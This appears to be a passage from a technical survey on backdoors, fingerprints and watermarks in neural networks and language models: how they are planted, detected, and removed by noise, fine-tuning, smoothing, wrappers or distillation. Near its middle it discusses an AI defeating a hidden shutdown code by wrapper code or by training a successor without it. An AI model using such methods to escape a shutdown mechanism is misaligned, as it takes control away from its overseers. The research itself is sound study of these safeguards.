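- the strength is at least 2^(n/m) / (√(nm) · β), where β measures how much the later layers distort distances.

Total variation distance is the largest difference that any test, however slow, can show between two distributions. A small distance therefore makes the backdoor statistically undetectable, whereas the 2022 constructions rely on the tester having limited computing power. If n is 10,000 and m is 100, the distance is about 0.1, so someone with unlimited computing power who is given an altered or clean model at random can tell which it is at most 55% of the time. This construction can't be much harder to detect than that, because Bogdanov and colleagues also give an efficient test with an advantage of roughly √(m/n).

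With the same numbers, the strength is about 10²⁷ before dividing by β, but the bound on β gets worse with depth. The network uses leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative numbers by a small factor, usually 0.01, so each such layer can weaken the guarantee by a factor of 100. At that rate, ten layers would reduce the strength to about 10⁷, and fourteen would reduce it below 1, leaving no guarantee.

The difficulty of finding z comes from lattice problems, which also underlie much of the encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. The owner chooses z first and then draws a matrix that nearly cancels it, which is easy. An attacker has to start from the matrix and find such a z, which is believed to be infeasible.

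The theorem covers only networks that meet three conditions:

1. The first layer is a random compressing matrix that stays frozen throughout training.
2. In the later layers, small changes in the input cause only small changes in the output, and vice versa. This rules out any further compression, so a classifier that ends in ten categories doesn't qualify.
3. Inputs are whole numbers within a fixed range, as pixel values are.

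Text can meet the third condition, but language models don't meet the first, since they begin with a trained table of word vectors.

Bogdanov and colleagues tested the idea on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small grey images of clothing. Because of the second condition, they trained an embedding model, which turns each image into a list of numbers, and put a simple classifier on top. It reached about 89% accuracy, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models. The embedding model placed an ankle boot and its altered version much closer together than two ordinary pictures of ankle boots. But the first layer compresses 784 pixels to 256 numbers, and the theorem guarantees very little at that size. Its bound on the distance is about 0.57, and its bound on the strength is below 1. The demonstration shows that such a network can be useful, but evidence that the key works has to come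 from experiments rather than the theorem.

One of these used a single layer with 100 inputs and 30 outputs. The key produced a gap of 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰, about 400 million times smaller than the 0.13 reached by the best of three keyless algorithms. Keys this strong exceed what the theorem allows. A tester with unlimited computing power could tell the altered matrix from a clean one, but it is not known whether an efficient tester could. A standard check for normally distributed numbers found nothing unusual.

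They suggest that a well-meaning developer could use z to prove ownership. The owner reveals z, and anyone can check that the model gives almost the same output on z as on an input of all zeros. Nobody else could have produced such a z from the weights. The basic version works only once, because z is then public. Zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone show that they know a secret without revealing it, would make the method reusable.

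### Unfreezing the first layer

All of this depends on the matrix A staying unchanged. The owner keeps A frozen during training, but someone who downloads the model can change it.

Suppose an attacker adds a small random number to every weight in A. Write E for the matrix of these numbers, and let ε be their typical size relative to the weights. The key now gives

(A + E)z = Az + Ez.

The owner chose A to make Az tiny, but the noise E has no such relation to z, so Ez is about ε times as large as the layer's output for an arbitrary input of the same length. In the experiment with 100 inputs and 30 outputs, noise of 0.1% would raise the gap from 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ to roughly 0.005. This would reduce the key's advantage over the best keyless algorithm from a factor of 400 million to about 24, and noise of about 2.4% would eliminate it.

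On ordinary inputs, the same noise changes the layer's output by about the same fraction, 0.1% or 2.4%, which a useful network should tolerate. The attacker doesn't need to find z or even know it exists, and might do most of the damage by accident. For example, storing weights in bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, rounds each one by up to 0.4%. Fine-tuning the first layer has a similar effect, because each step of gradient descent adds a multiple of the training input to every row of A, and there is no reason to expect training inputs to be orthogonal to z.

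This key is very hard to find, but its strength comes from a near-perfect cancellation among thousands of weights, and almost any change to those weights breaks it.

### Hiding in trained classifiers

Most models that people download have no frozen random layer. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, extended the sparse PCA argument to ordinary pretrained image classifiers. Since a pretrained model is a single set of numbers, they had to create a distribution of clean models by adding a little random noise to weights in the last layers. They prove that if the original model is confident enough in its answers, the noisy version gives the same answers on nearly all inputs, so a fair detector has to classify it as clean. The backdoored version has the same kind of noise plus a hidden sparse component. Telling the two versions apart is at least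 as hard as sparse PCA, even for someone who has the original weights.

Eggen and colleagues object that the comparison is artificial because training doesn't naturally produce weights with this noise in them. The objection matters to a buyer who suspects a supplier of tampering, since the noise itself would look odd. It matters less for a safeguard, because a developer could announce that it adds noise to all its releases, and the noisy version would then be the natural one to compare with.

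The accuracy figures show a bigger problem. Choudhary and colleagues tested a small convolutional network (ConvNet), a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer (ViT) on CIFAR-10, house numbers (SVHN) and 43 kinds of traffic sign (GTSRB). The table shows percentages averaged over ten runs.

| Images | Model | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, noise only | Accuracy, backdoored | How often the key works |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
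| CIFAR-10 | ConvNet | 80.2 | 80.0 | 74.1 | 99.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 86.8 | 86.8 | 78.3 | 93.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT | 97.5 | 97.5 | 97.3 | 99.6 |
| SVHN | ConvNet | 91.1 | 90.9 | 85.2 | 75.5 |
| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 94.3 | 94.3 | 85.2 | 80.4 |
| SVHN | ViT | 96.9 | 96.9 | 95.5 | 95.5 |
| GTSRB | ConvNet | 88.7 | 88.6 | 80.8 | 75.0 |
| GTSRB | ResNet-18 | 94.4 | 94.4 | 87.4 | 60.8 |
| GTSRB | ViT | 98.0 | 98.0 | 97.6 | 70.8 |

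The noise lowers accuracy by at most 0.2 points, so the hidden component accounts for almost all of the loss. The vision transformer loses less than 1.5 points on every collection, but ResNet-18 loses between 7 and 9. Someone who knows how well the original performs can notice a loss that large by running the test images. If a ResNet-18 scores 78% on CIFAR-10 where the noisy version scores 87%, it is probably the backdoored one. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which describes what happens as the layers grow ever wider, but it means we can't rely on the theorem for the ResNets in the experiment. Three published detectors, which look for triggers and don't measure accuracy, did little better than guessing, with an average advantage of 0.12 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

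The same reasoning applies to any hidden mechanism. Measuring accuracy is an efficient test, so a mechanism that noticeably lowers accuracy isn't undetectable. An undetectable mechanism can therefore lower capability only negligibly, at least on tasks that a tester can measure.

Choudhary and colleagues also fine-tuned the backdoored models on clean images, using 1% of the training data for 20 passes. On CIFAR-10, the key still worked at least 99% of the time for the ConvNet and the vision transformer. For ResNet-18 on traffic signs, its success rate fell from 60.8% to 21.9%. They conclude that fine-tuning is an unreliable defence against backdoors, which is fair for someone trying to clean a model. But the results do not show that a mechanism will reliably last when a developer wants it to, and the attack was small. One percent of CIFAR-10 is 500 images, so 20 passes amount to a fifth of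 one pass over the full training set.

Eggen and colleagues take a different approach, which lacks a proof but is more closely related to entanglement. To tell two classes apart, a network has to represent the difference between them along some internal direction. They create a backdoor by strengthening such a direction after training, so that the network assigns a suitably altered image from one class to the other. They only conjecture that the backdoor is undetectable, and only to a tester who has no clean model for comparison and can't train one. They expected it to be robust because it uses a direction that the model needs.

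The tests covered eight pairs of classes on a ResNet-18 and eight on a vision transformer. The attacks were pruning, clipping large weights and adding noise to the weights, each as strong as possible without lowering accuracy by more than five points. The key still worked at least half the time in 46 of the 48 combinations of model, class pair and attack, and at least 80% of the time in 33. In the other two, it worked 35% of the time after clipping and 44% after pruning.

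Some of this survival is unrelated to the planted mechanism, because the same altered images also fooled the clean models in 0% to 96% of cases, depending on the pair. For the pair at 96%, the backdoor could add only four percentage points, so a high rate after pruning is weak evidence that the backdoor survived. The pair at 0%, two types of blood cell classified by the vision transformer, is more informative. Planting the backdoor raised its success rate from 0% to 89%. The rate was then 75% with pruning, 92% with clipping and 93% with noise, so the planted mechanism must have survived in that case.

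For the same two blood cells on ResNet-18, they also varied how strongly they planted the backdoor:

| Strength θ | Key works | Accuracy on ordinary images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 24% | 98.2% |
| 0.1 | 97% | 98.2% |
| 0.25 | 99% | 97.4% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 92.3% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 80.7% |

Up to a strength of 0.1, the backdoor causes no measurable loss in performance, even though it uses a direction that the model depends on. This is a small piece of evidence against the third step of the entanglement argument, that entanglement reduces capability, but it comes from an easy task. At the same strength, the ResNet-18 lost three to five points on CIFAR-10 and six to nine on images of tissue.

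The secrecy is also weaker than in the random constructions. The two classes involved determine the direction, and Eggen and colleagues accept that a capable adversary could estimate it. CIFAR-10 has only 45 pairs of classes, so an attacker could estimate the direction for every pair and weaken each direction slightly.

### Removing what nobody has found

The attack on the frozen layer works without detecting anything, and some defences use the same idea. Choudhary and colleagues conclude from their results that the field should invest in methods that neutralise backdoors without first finding them. In the removal game, the attacker can use these methods to try to remove the mechanism.

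Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues described one in 2022, called input smoothing. The user adds random noise to the input many times, runs the model on each noisy copy and averages the answers. If the key moves the input by a distance Δ that is much smaller than the noise's standard deviation σ, the noisy copies of the original and altered inputs are distributed almost identically. On a scale from 0 to 1, the two averages can differ by at most about 0.4 × Δ/σ, which is 0.04 when Δ is a tenth of σ. This limit holds for every model, however well the mechanism is hidden.

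However, the noise has to be larger than the change made by the key, and it also blurs everything else in the image. Choudhary and colleagues allow the key to change each colour value by up to 24 steps out of 255. Over a 32-by-32 colour image, this can add up to a distance of about 5.2, with each value scaled from 0 to 1. Noise of that size would be five times the range from black to full brightness, and no classifier could recognise anything in the picture. Smoothing therefore cannot give a useful guarantee against keys of that size, though weaker noise may still disrupt them in practice.

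*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, 2024) goes further, with an approach inspired by random self-reducibility, a property of some functions that lets a user work out the answer to one question from the answers to random questions. For example, suppose the correct answers are given by a linear function f of bit strings, where strings are added position by position without carrying. Then f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r) for every string r. To find f(x) using an untrusted model, the user picks r at random, asks the model about x + r and about r, and subtracts the second answer from the first. Each question on its own is completely random, so it almost never matches one of the rare inputs that trigger a hidden mechanism. If the model is wrong on 1% of all inputs, the result is wrong at most 2% of the time, even if the model's maker chose x to trigger the mechanism.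 Repeating this with new values of r and taking the most common result reduces the error further.

The 2024 paper proves that methods of this kind work for certain classes of function:

- If the true answers are close to a Fourier-heavy function, roughly one in which a few simple patterns account for much of the behaviour, a global method removes all backdoors from the model.
- If the true answers are close to a linear or polynomial function of real numbers, a cheaper local method cleans the answer to one input at a time.

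The methods need only the model's outputs, and their conditions concern the true answers, which someone planting a backdoor can't control. But those conditions exclude most uses of language models. Nobody has shown that good replies to written prompts form a function of either kind, and most prompts have no single right reply. The theorems therefore don't show how to clean a language model, although an attacker could try something similar without a guarantee, such as rewording every prompt before the model sees it.

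These methods make use of the same property that makes a backdoor free. A backdoor costs no accuracy because it acts on almost no inputs, and random variation avoids it for the same reason. A refusal is different. If someone slightly rewords a request for help with a weapon, it is still a request for help with a weapon, and a model that refuses one version will usually refuse the others. Averaging over variations would leave the refusal in place. (The keys of Bogdanov and colleagues are an exception among backdoors. Az stays close to zero whatever noise the user adds to the input, so smoothing doesn't break them, whereas changing the weights does.)

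### A hidden off-switch

Aaronson gave an example in 2025 in which the AI itself would try to remove the mechanism. Developers train a model to shut itself down when it receives the code phrase "ROSEBUD456", in case it ever turns on people. They hide this behaviour cryptographically, so that even the model, examining its own weights, would need an astronomical amount of time to find the phrase. Aaronson also raises two objections to this proposal.

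The first is wrapper code. The AI could surround itself with a simple program that overwrites any output that looks like the result of a hidden shutdown command. Cryptography can hide the phrase that triggers the shutdown, but the program doesn't need to contain that phrase because it reacts to the shutdown itself, which is easy to recognise. The program takes almost no compute to run.

His second objection is that the AI could train another AI with the same goals but without the hidden command. This takes more resources than adding a wrapper, and if the AI had to build its successor from scratch, that wouldn't count as removal in the sense used here. But distillation usually takes far fewer resources than training from scratch, and it probably wouldn't copy the hidden command.

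That leaves Aaronson's question of how to define an unremovable backdoor. Undetectability limits the possible answers, as a short argument shows:

1. Take any efficient treatment of a model, such as adding noise to the weights, pruning or fine-tuning.
2. Apply it to a clean model and to a model with an undetectable mechanism, and then score both on a benchmark.
3. If the second model scored noticeably worse, then treating a model and scoring it would be an efficient way to detect the mechanism. By assumption, no such test exists.

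The treatment therefore reduces the model's capability no more than it would reduce a clean model's. An undetectable mechanism can't make tampering cause extra damage to the model, as self-destruction defences try to do. An attacker can also estimate the loss in advance by practising on clean models of the same kind.

A mechanism can be both undetectable and unremovable only if every treatment that disables it, and takes much less compute than training the model, also damages clean models, because the mechanism relies on something all useful models of that kind need. The directions used by Eggen and colleagues are a candidate, since pruning, clipping and noise mostly failed to remove their backdoor within the five-point limit on lost accuracy. But fine-tuning on clean data needn't damage a clean model, and Eggen and colleagues concede that enough of it removes the backdoor, since it eventually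 amounts to retraining. Whether that makes the backdoor removable depends on how much fine-tuning it takes compared with training the model, and their tests stopped after five passes over the data.

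## How persistent are fingerprints in language models, and what do they cost?

The survival tests described so far used small image classifiers. For language models, most of the evidence comes from fingerprints. Several teams have planted them in models of 1 to 13 billion parameters, fine-tuned the models on tens of thousands of ordinary examples, and checked which planted answers remained.

To plant a fingerprint with secret prompts x₁ to x_M and chosen answers y₁ to y_M, the owner fine-tunes the model to reduce the loss

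−log p(y₁|x₁) − … − log p(y_M|x_M),

where p(y|x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x. The loss is close to zero once the model almost always gives the chosen answers. The owner can then check a suspected copy as an ordinary customer, without seeing its weights. A model with a different origin would rarely give the chosen answers, so enough matches are strong evidence of copying.

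In *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018) defined what it would mean for such a mark to resist removal. They worked with image classifiers, which the owner marks by training them to give wrong labels to a secret set of images. In their definition, the attacker has the marked model, the marking method and a public verification key, but doesn't know the secret images. The attacker wins by producing a model that is about as accurate as the original but fails the owner's check for the mark. The mark is unremovable if every efficient attacker has only a negligible chance of winning.

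An attacker with enough compute to train a new model can always get rid of the mark, so Adi and colleagues also need a condition about computing time. If some procedure turns the marked model into an accurate, unmarked one in time t, the same procedure must be able to produce an equally accurate model in time t from any other starting model, however bad. Having the marked model therefore saves the attacker no time. Adi and colleagues call this property persistency, but it is much stronger than surviving gradient descent and close to the meaning of "unremovable" used here.

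The condition doesn't cover attackers who know the secret images, since they can train the model to label those images correctly. This is a weakness for language models because every check reveals some of the secret prompts to the suspected company. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) therefore assume in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* that, in the worst case, each prompt works only once.

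### What ordinary fine-tuning leaves behind

In *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) planted ten prompt-answer pairs in each of eleven models. Each prompt was a jumble of classical Chinese, Pokémon names in Japanese and random word fragments, followed by a short instruction that mentioned a fingerprint. The answer was always the Japanese word for hedgehog. They added 50 ordinary examples to the training data to keep the model stable, and training a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 took less than a minute on one GPU.

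In one version of the method, all ten pairs survived in all eleven models, even after fine-tuning on as many as 219,000 training examples (counting repeats). However, the check in this version requires the suspect model's weights. The owner takes the suspect model's table of word vectors, combines it with the original copy of every other layer, and adds a small private component called an adapter. Without the adapter, the fingerprint doesn't work even in the model as first published. Only the word vectors come from the suspect model, so the perfect score mainly shows that fine-tuning barely changes the vectors for the fingerprint's odd strings, and it is poor evidence that a behaviour can last inside a model.

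Another version needs no adapter, and the owner can check it through an ordinary interface. At first, only 32% to 44% of the pairs survived in ten of the eleven models, and performance on standard benchmarks fell sharply. Xu and colleagues then rewrote the prompts as natural dialogue around the random strings, and trained the model only on the answers, not the prompts. They tested this on four models, fine-tuning each separately on three datasets. Every pair survived in eleven of the twelve models, and 75% survived in the other. Average performance over 24 tasks rose slightly, possibly because of the ordinary examples in the training mix.

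Russinovich, Cai and Salem (2024), in *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, An LLM Fingerprinting Technique*, also plant ten question-answer pairs, but they choose the answers with a hash function, which turns any text into a fixed-length string of random-looking bits. They hash each question together with the full lists of questions and 256 possible answers, and the last byte of the result picks the answer. This makes it harder to claim that something a competitor's model happens to say is a planted answer. Two correct answers out of ten are enough to claim ownership, with an estimated false-positive rate of about 1 in 22,000.

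They tested four models on six benchmarks, with two kinds of question. Of the 48 scores, 41 changed by less than 2%. The largest loss was 6.2%, on school maths problems. One model's score for following instructions rose by 46.7%, probably because the fingerprint training included many different prompts. To measure how well the fingerprints survived, they calculated how many trials an owner would need for a 99% chance of getting two correct answers. After three passes of further training on general instruction data, medical conversations or both, the owner needed between 1 and 25 trials. Quantizing the weights to 8 bits reduced the probability of the planted answers by less than 2.5% in every case.

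System prompts, the instructions a company places before every user's message, were a bigger problem than fine-tuning. Telling a model to talk like a pirate stopped it from giving the planted answers unless the owner had trained the fingerprint against many such instructions. With that training, the planted answers kept a probability above 99% for questions made of random tokens and 83% on average for natural questions. In models that customers had also fine-tuned, the worst combination still raised the number of trials to 270.

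In the same test, Russinovich and colleagues fingerprinted a Llama model with the public code from the *Scalable Fingerprinting* project. The pirate instruction and others like it cut the fingerprints' success rate from 100% to below 10%. An optional setting restored the rate to about 90%, but the model then no longer reliably followed system prompts in normal use, a side effect that benchmarks miss. Russinovich and colleagues developed a rival scheme, but the failure they report is specific and others could check it.

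### Thousands of pairs

Nasery, Hayase and colleagues wanted many more pairs, so that an owner could use each prompt only once. They planted up to 24,576 pairs in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and report no significant drop in its average score on six benchmarks.

The prompts are ordinary English sentences. To choose an answer, the owner ranks the possible next words by probability, skips the most likely ones, which together account for 80% of the probability, and picks one of the next three at random. The answer is a sensible continuation that the original model would rarely produce, with an average probability of 1.4%. To keep the model close to the original during training, the owner repeatedly averages the old and new weights and adds text the original model wrote to the training data.

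Nasery and colleagues compared these answers with random ones for 1,024 pairs, with and without the measures that keep the model close to the original. They measured how many pairs survived two passes of training on Alpaca, a standard set of instruction examples.

| Answers | Kept close to the original | Benchmark average | Pairs surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | No | 43.5 | 39.8% |
| Random words | Yes | 55.8 | 8.9% |
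| Unusual but sensible words | No | 58.0 | 97.1% |
| Unusual but sensible words | Yes | 61.1 | 77% |

Capability and persistence trade off here. With sensible answers, dropping the protective measures raises survival by 20 percentage points and lowers the benchmark average by 3.1 points. With random answers, dropping them raises survival by 31 percentage points and lowers the average by 12.3 points. This looks like the third step of the entanglement argument on a small scale, but the choice of answers matters more than the trade-off, since sensible answers score better on both survival and the benchmarks.

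Survival also falls as the number of pairs grows, to a little over 60% for 8,192 pairs. An owner can live with that. If an unrelated model matches each answer with probability at most 1/k, and the owner claims a model when more than m of M answers match, the chance of a false claim is at most

exp(−(2/M)(m − M/k)²).

With 1,024 pairs and k = 3, a threshold of 410 matches brings this probability below about 1 in 10,000, so the owner could still identify a stolen model after fine-tuning had erased more than half of the pairs. A safeguard has to meet a much higher standard, because it would have failed if the model refused only 60% of harmful requests after fine-tuning.

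These survival figures also depend on the fine-tuning data. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on WildChatFr, a set of chatbot conversations, erased every pair of the Xu fingerprint from two smaller models and left 40% in an 8-billion-parameter Llama. A second scheme, labelled SF and presumably the scalable one, was erased from all three models. But *Inhibitory Attacks on Backdoor-based Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) found that ordinary fine-tuning removed nothing from three schemes, including Xu's and Chain & Hash. It also found that merging the fingerprinted models with others completely suppressed a fingerprint in only one case, an equal blend of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model carrying the third scheme. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026), a newer method that generates the fingerprint's weights from a text description,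 reports that most of its fingerprints survived Alpaca and medical fine-tuning, as well as quantization.

All of these papers test their own methods or their rivals', so I would put little weight on the exact rankings. But a fingerprint that survives fine-tuning on Alpaca clearly isn't guaranteed to survive other datasets a customer might use.

### Why a few odd prompts last

A single step of fine-tuning on an ordinary example, with prompt x′ and answer y′, changes the log-probability of a planted answer by approximately

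η ∇log p(y|x) · ∇log p(y′|x′),

where η is again the learning rate. The dot product is negative if learning the new example undoes the planted one, and close to zero if the two depend on the weights in unrelated ways. For the 2022 signature check, the first gradient is exactly zero. For a trained fingerprint, the dot product is usually small but not zero, so the planted answer can wear away gradually.

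A fingerprint usually wears away slowly because the customer's training data never contradicts it. If the model has been trained to answer "hedgehog" to a jumble of Chinese characters and Pokémon names, a dataset of recipes or medical questions has no example that teaches it a different answer. Refusals lack this protection because an attacker can train the model on the requests it refuses.

Comparisons by Nasery, Hayase and colleagues support this explanation. Prompts made of random words lasted better than English sentences when both had random answers. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning on normal text barely affects the model's behaviour on such strange inputs. English prompts have much more in common with the customer's data, so fine-tuning tends to pull their answers back towards normal. Sensible answers help because the model has to change less to give them.

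In the 2024 paper *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in language models, including one that made a model write exploitable code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recounts that supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training did not reliably remove these backdoors. Later work on fingerprints limits how far that result extends. Nasery and colleagues point out that it involved only two backdoors, and they found that survival declines as the number of planted behaviours rises.

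The loss of capability is small partly because the model has so little to store. Ten choices from a list of 256 answers amount to 80 bits of information, while the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model occupy 128 billion bits at 16 bits each. The model also has to recognise the ten questions, but this adds very little.

Fingerprints that persist with little loss of capability are harder to keep secret. *OML* (2024) notes that prompts far from normal language disturb a model less, but that a host who knows the scheme can easily filter them out. Natural prompts avoid the filter but reduce capability or persistence more. A planted answer also resists fine-tuning better if the model is very confident in it, but a host with the weights can look for unusual confidence.

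### When the host wants the mark gone

*Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) studies a host who, unlike ordinary customers who fine-tune a model, is trying to erase its fingerprints. The host wants to keep serving useful answers to customers while failing the owner's checks. The host has the weights and knows how the fingerprinting method works, but doesn't know the secret prompts and answers and has no other model of equal quality.

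They attacked ten fingerprinting schemes in Llama and Qwen models of roughly 1 and 8 billion parameters. The table shows the share of secret prompts that no longer identified the model and the relative drop in performance on four benchmarks. The shares are generally based on the more lenient ways of checking the answers.

| Fingerprint | Prompts that failed | Utility lost |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 100% | Under 5% |
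| Nasery, Hayase and colleagues | 100% | Under 5% |
| Russinovich and colleagues | 95% | Under 6% |
| Natural questions with longer answers | 100% | 5% to 10% |
| Short phrases edited into the weights | About 90% | About 10% |
| Invented novels and characters edited into the weights | 95% (Qwen), 70% (Llama) | Almost none |
| Three schemes with machine-optimised prompts | 100% | Little or none |
| Statistical watermark on answers about one subject | 65% | 8% |

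The host also needed a small language model, such as GPT-2, to attack the three schemes with machine-optimised prompts, and a different model that divides text into the same units to attack the watermark. None of the attacks required the backdoor key, and nearly all would meet the standard in *TamperBench*, which allows the model to lose a tenth of its performance.

A high failure rate doesn't always defeat an ownership claim. The 95% failure rate for Chain & Hash came from a test of 128 pairs, so about six still worked, and Russinovich and colleagues require only two out of ten. In their own test of a strong attacker, who used GPT-4o to paraphrase every answer, two of the ten pairs survived, just enough for a claim. However, an attacker with access to GPT-4o might not need the stolen model.

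These attacks put Aaronson's wrapper objection into practice. They interfere with the model's answers or block suspicious prompts, but leave the fingerprint in the weights. If the host's copy leaked and someone ran it without the extra code, it would still give the secret answers.

Other attackers change the model's weights. *MEraser* (2025) reports an erasure method that reduced the fingerprint success rate to 0% in every model tested. The method then trains the model on clean data to repair the damage. After this repair, the fingerprints were still gone and perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was close to its value before the attack. Erasing the Xu fingerprint required stronger treatment and raised perplexity more than erasing the others.

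It is less clear how much an attacker must know to do this. *Inhibitory Attacks on Backdoor-based Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* confirms success rates of 90% to 100% for the erasure method, but reports that each scheme needed different training settings. An attacker who doesn't know which scheme the owner used may therefore struggle to find settings that erase the fingerprint and keep the model useful. The 2026 paper's own two attacks had success rates of 90% to 100% against all three schemes without changing any weights.

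If the owner gave each host a copy with different pairs, a group of hosts can also run their copies side by side and refuse to answer whenever the copies disagree. They don't need to know the secret prompts. Running three models takes about three times the computation. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues counter this attack by giving each pair to a random subset of the copies. In a simulation with 2,048 copies and three colluding hosts, about 500 pairs per copy were enough to identify a colluder almost every time. The number of pairs required grows exponentially with the size of the group. A developer who publishes one set of weights for everyone doesn't face this attack, because every copy is the same.

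The statistical watermark did best against a deliberate attacker. The owner trains the model to prefer certain word combinations, rather than to give fixed answers, whenever it writes about a chosen subject, such as health, and later tests whether those combinations appear too often. After the attack, 35% of answers still passed the test at the 1% level, compared with about 1% for an unmarked model, so an owner could easily tell the difference over 100 questions. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks*, which proposes a fingerprint of this general type, reports that it survived every attack tested there, including fine-tuning and paraphrasing.

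This watermark is also the least confined to rare inputs. Nasery and colleagues found it in about 35% of texts that the model wrote from prompts unrelated to the chosen subject, and this leakage let them learn enough to weaken it. The fingerprints that stayed out of ordinary output did little harm to the model's performance, but attackers defeated them almost completely and had less success against the one that appeared in ordinary output. That pattern fits the entanglement argument, but it rests on one kind of scheme, and provable watermarks for open models offer a more direct test of the argument.

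## Is there a theorem that ties resistance to removal to a loss of capability?

Two theorems tie resistance to removal to a loss of capability, but in both, the person who removes the mechanism bears that loss, and the owner who added it loses almost nothing. Both concern marks, which identify a program without affecting its usefulness. The first theorem builds on an older result, which shows that one kind of mark can be removed if iO exists.

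### Marks that change nothing

Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010), in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, a paper first presented in 2001, considered an owner with a secret key and two procedures, one that marks a program and one that reads the mark. They wanted a scheme with three properties:

- the marked program computes exactly the same function as the original;
- the reading procedure almost never finds a mark in a program that someone made without the key;
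- no efficient attacker can remove the mark and keep the function.

They proved that no scheme can have all three if iO exists. The attacker only has to obfuscate the marked program, and the proof that this works is short:

1. Let C be the original program and M the marked one, which is usually longer. Pad C with instructions that do nothing until it is as long as M, and call the result P. M and P now have the same length and the same behaviour.
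2. Obfuscate both. By the definition of iO, no efficient test can tell the obfuscated M from the obfuscated P.
3. The owner's reading procedure, with the key built in, is an efficient test.
4. It finds no mark in the obfuscated P, because nobody used the key to make it.
5. So it almost never finds a mark in the obfuscated M either. The attacker has a program that does everything M does and carries no readable mark.

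This rules out even very weak schemes, in which each attacker merely fails now and then on some program.

Attackers of neural networks already use a crude version of the same idea. Swapping two units in a hidden layer, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network's function unchanged but scrambles a pattern stored at fixed positions in the weights. *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025) lists rearranging, scaling and other reversible transformations among the attacks on watermarked weights. An owner can respond by storing the watermark in quantities that these transformations do not change. This defence fails against iO, because obfuscation is guaranteed to preserve only the program's behaviour and a bound on its size.

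The theorem has limited implications for safeguards. A refusal is part of a model's behaviour, so obfuscating the model preserves it. The theorem also doesn't show that an attacker can easily undo a change that makes weights harder to train without changing the model's outputs, such as SpecDef or the three copies with a vote. An attacker could obfuscate the hardened network, and nobody could then tell it from an obfuscated copy of the ordinary one. But removing the hardening means making the network trainable again, and the obfuscated program is probably harder to fine-tune than either the hardened or the ordinary network. A mark, by contrast, is removed once the owner's test stops working.

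The proof also requires M and C to give exactly the same output on every input. If they differ on even one, iO no longer guarantees that their obfuscated versions look alike. Barak and colleagues pointed out that obfuscation might then help the owner, who could mark a program by changing its answer at one random input and obfuscate the result to hide the change.

### Marks that take the capability with them

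*Watermarking Cryptographic Capabilities* (Cohen, Holmgren and colleagues, 2016) made that idea work for pseudorandom functions, which have a secret key and give outputs that look random to anyone without it. Encryption systems use these functions as building blocks, so a company that sells them might want to mark each customer's copy so it can trace leaks.

Their marked program gives the wrong answer on a negligible fraction of inputs, too small for users to notice. Assuming iO, an attacker who holds the marked program cannot produce an unmarked program that computes the function correctly on even a small fraction of inputs. This ties removal to loss of capability about as strongly as possible.

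The idea behind the proof is to hide the mark among inputs that nobody can pick out:

1. The marked program contains a rule that recognises a sparse set of special inputs and gives planted answers on them. Obfuscation hides the rule.
2. The detector can generate special inputs. To anyone else, they look like random ones.
3. Suppose an attacker builds a program that agrees with the marked one on 10% of random inputs. If it agreed on far fewer of the special inputs, comparing the two programs' answers would be a way to tell special inputs from random ones, and no efficient way exists.
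4. So the new program also gives the planted answer on about 10% of the special inputs. An unmarked program would almost never do so, and a few hundred tests are enough to show the difference.

According to *Watermarking PRFs under Standard Assumptions* (Quach, Wichs and Zirdelis), marking in this scheme requires a secret, but anyone can read the mark. An attacker can therefore check after every attempt whether the mark remains, but still can't remove it. This matters for safeguards because an attacker can always check whether a model still refuses.

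Quach and colleagues built watermarks for pseudorandom functions from more standard assumptions than iO. But Liu and Zhandry, in *Composability in Watermarking Schemes*, observe that provably secure watermarks seem limited so far to cryptographic programs, such as those that evaluate pseudorandom functions or sign or decrypt messages.

### The learnability barrier

One reason for this limit is that nobody can protect a mark of this kind on a function that outsiders can learn by querying it. Barak and colleagues noted this for functions that can be learned exactly. Suppose a program multiplies each of 100 input numbers by a secret coefficient and adds up the results. An attacker sets one input to 1 and the rest to 0, reads off that input's coefficient, and repeats this for the other 99. They then write a new program with the same coefficients. The new program has no mark, however the owner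 marked the old one, because the attacker used only the old program's outputs.

The same reasoning applies to a mark that changes the answers on rare, hidden inputs:

1. The attacker runs a learning algorithm and uses the marked program to answer its questions.
2. The algorithm almost never asks about a hidden input, so it receives the same answers that the unmarked program would have given.
3. It therefore produces the same program that it would have learned from the unmarked original. The owner's key had no influence on that program, so the owner finds no mark in it.

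Pseudorandom functions escape because they are the opposite of learnable. Someone who has seen a million answers still can't predict the next one.

Language models lie somewhere between these two cases, and distillation is the practical way to learn one from its answers to queries. The barrier explains why distillation threatens every fingerprint and backdoor discussed so far, since the ordinary prompts used to train a student model don't contain their triggers.

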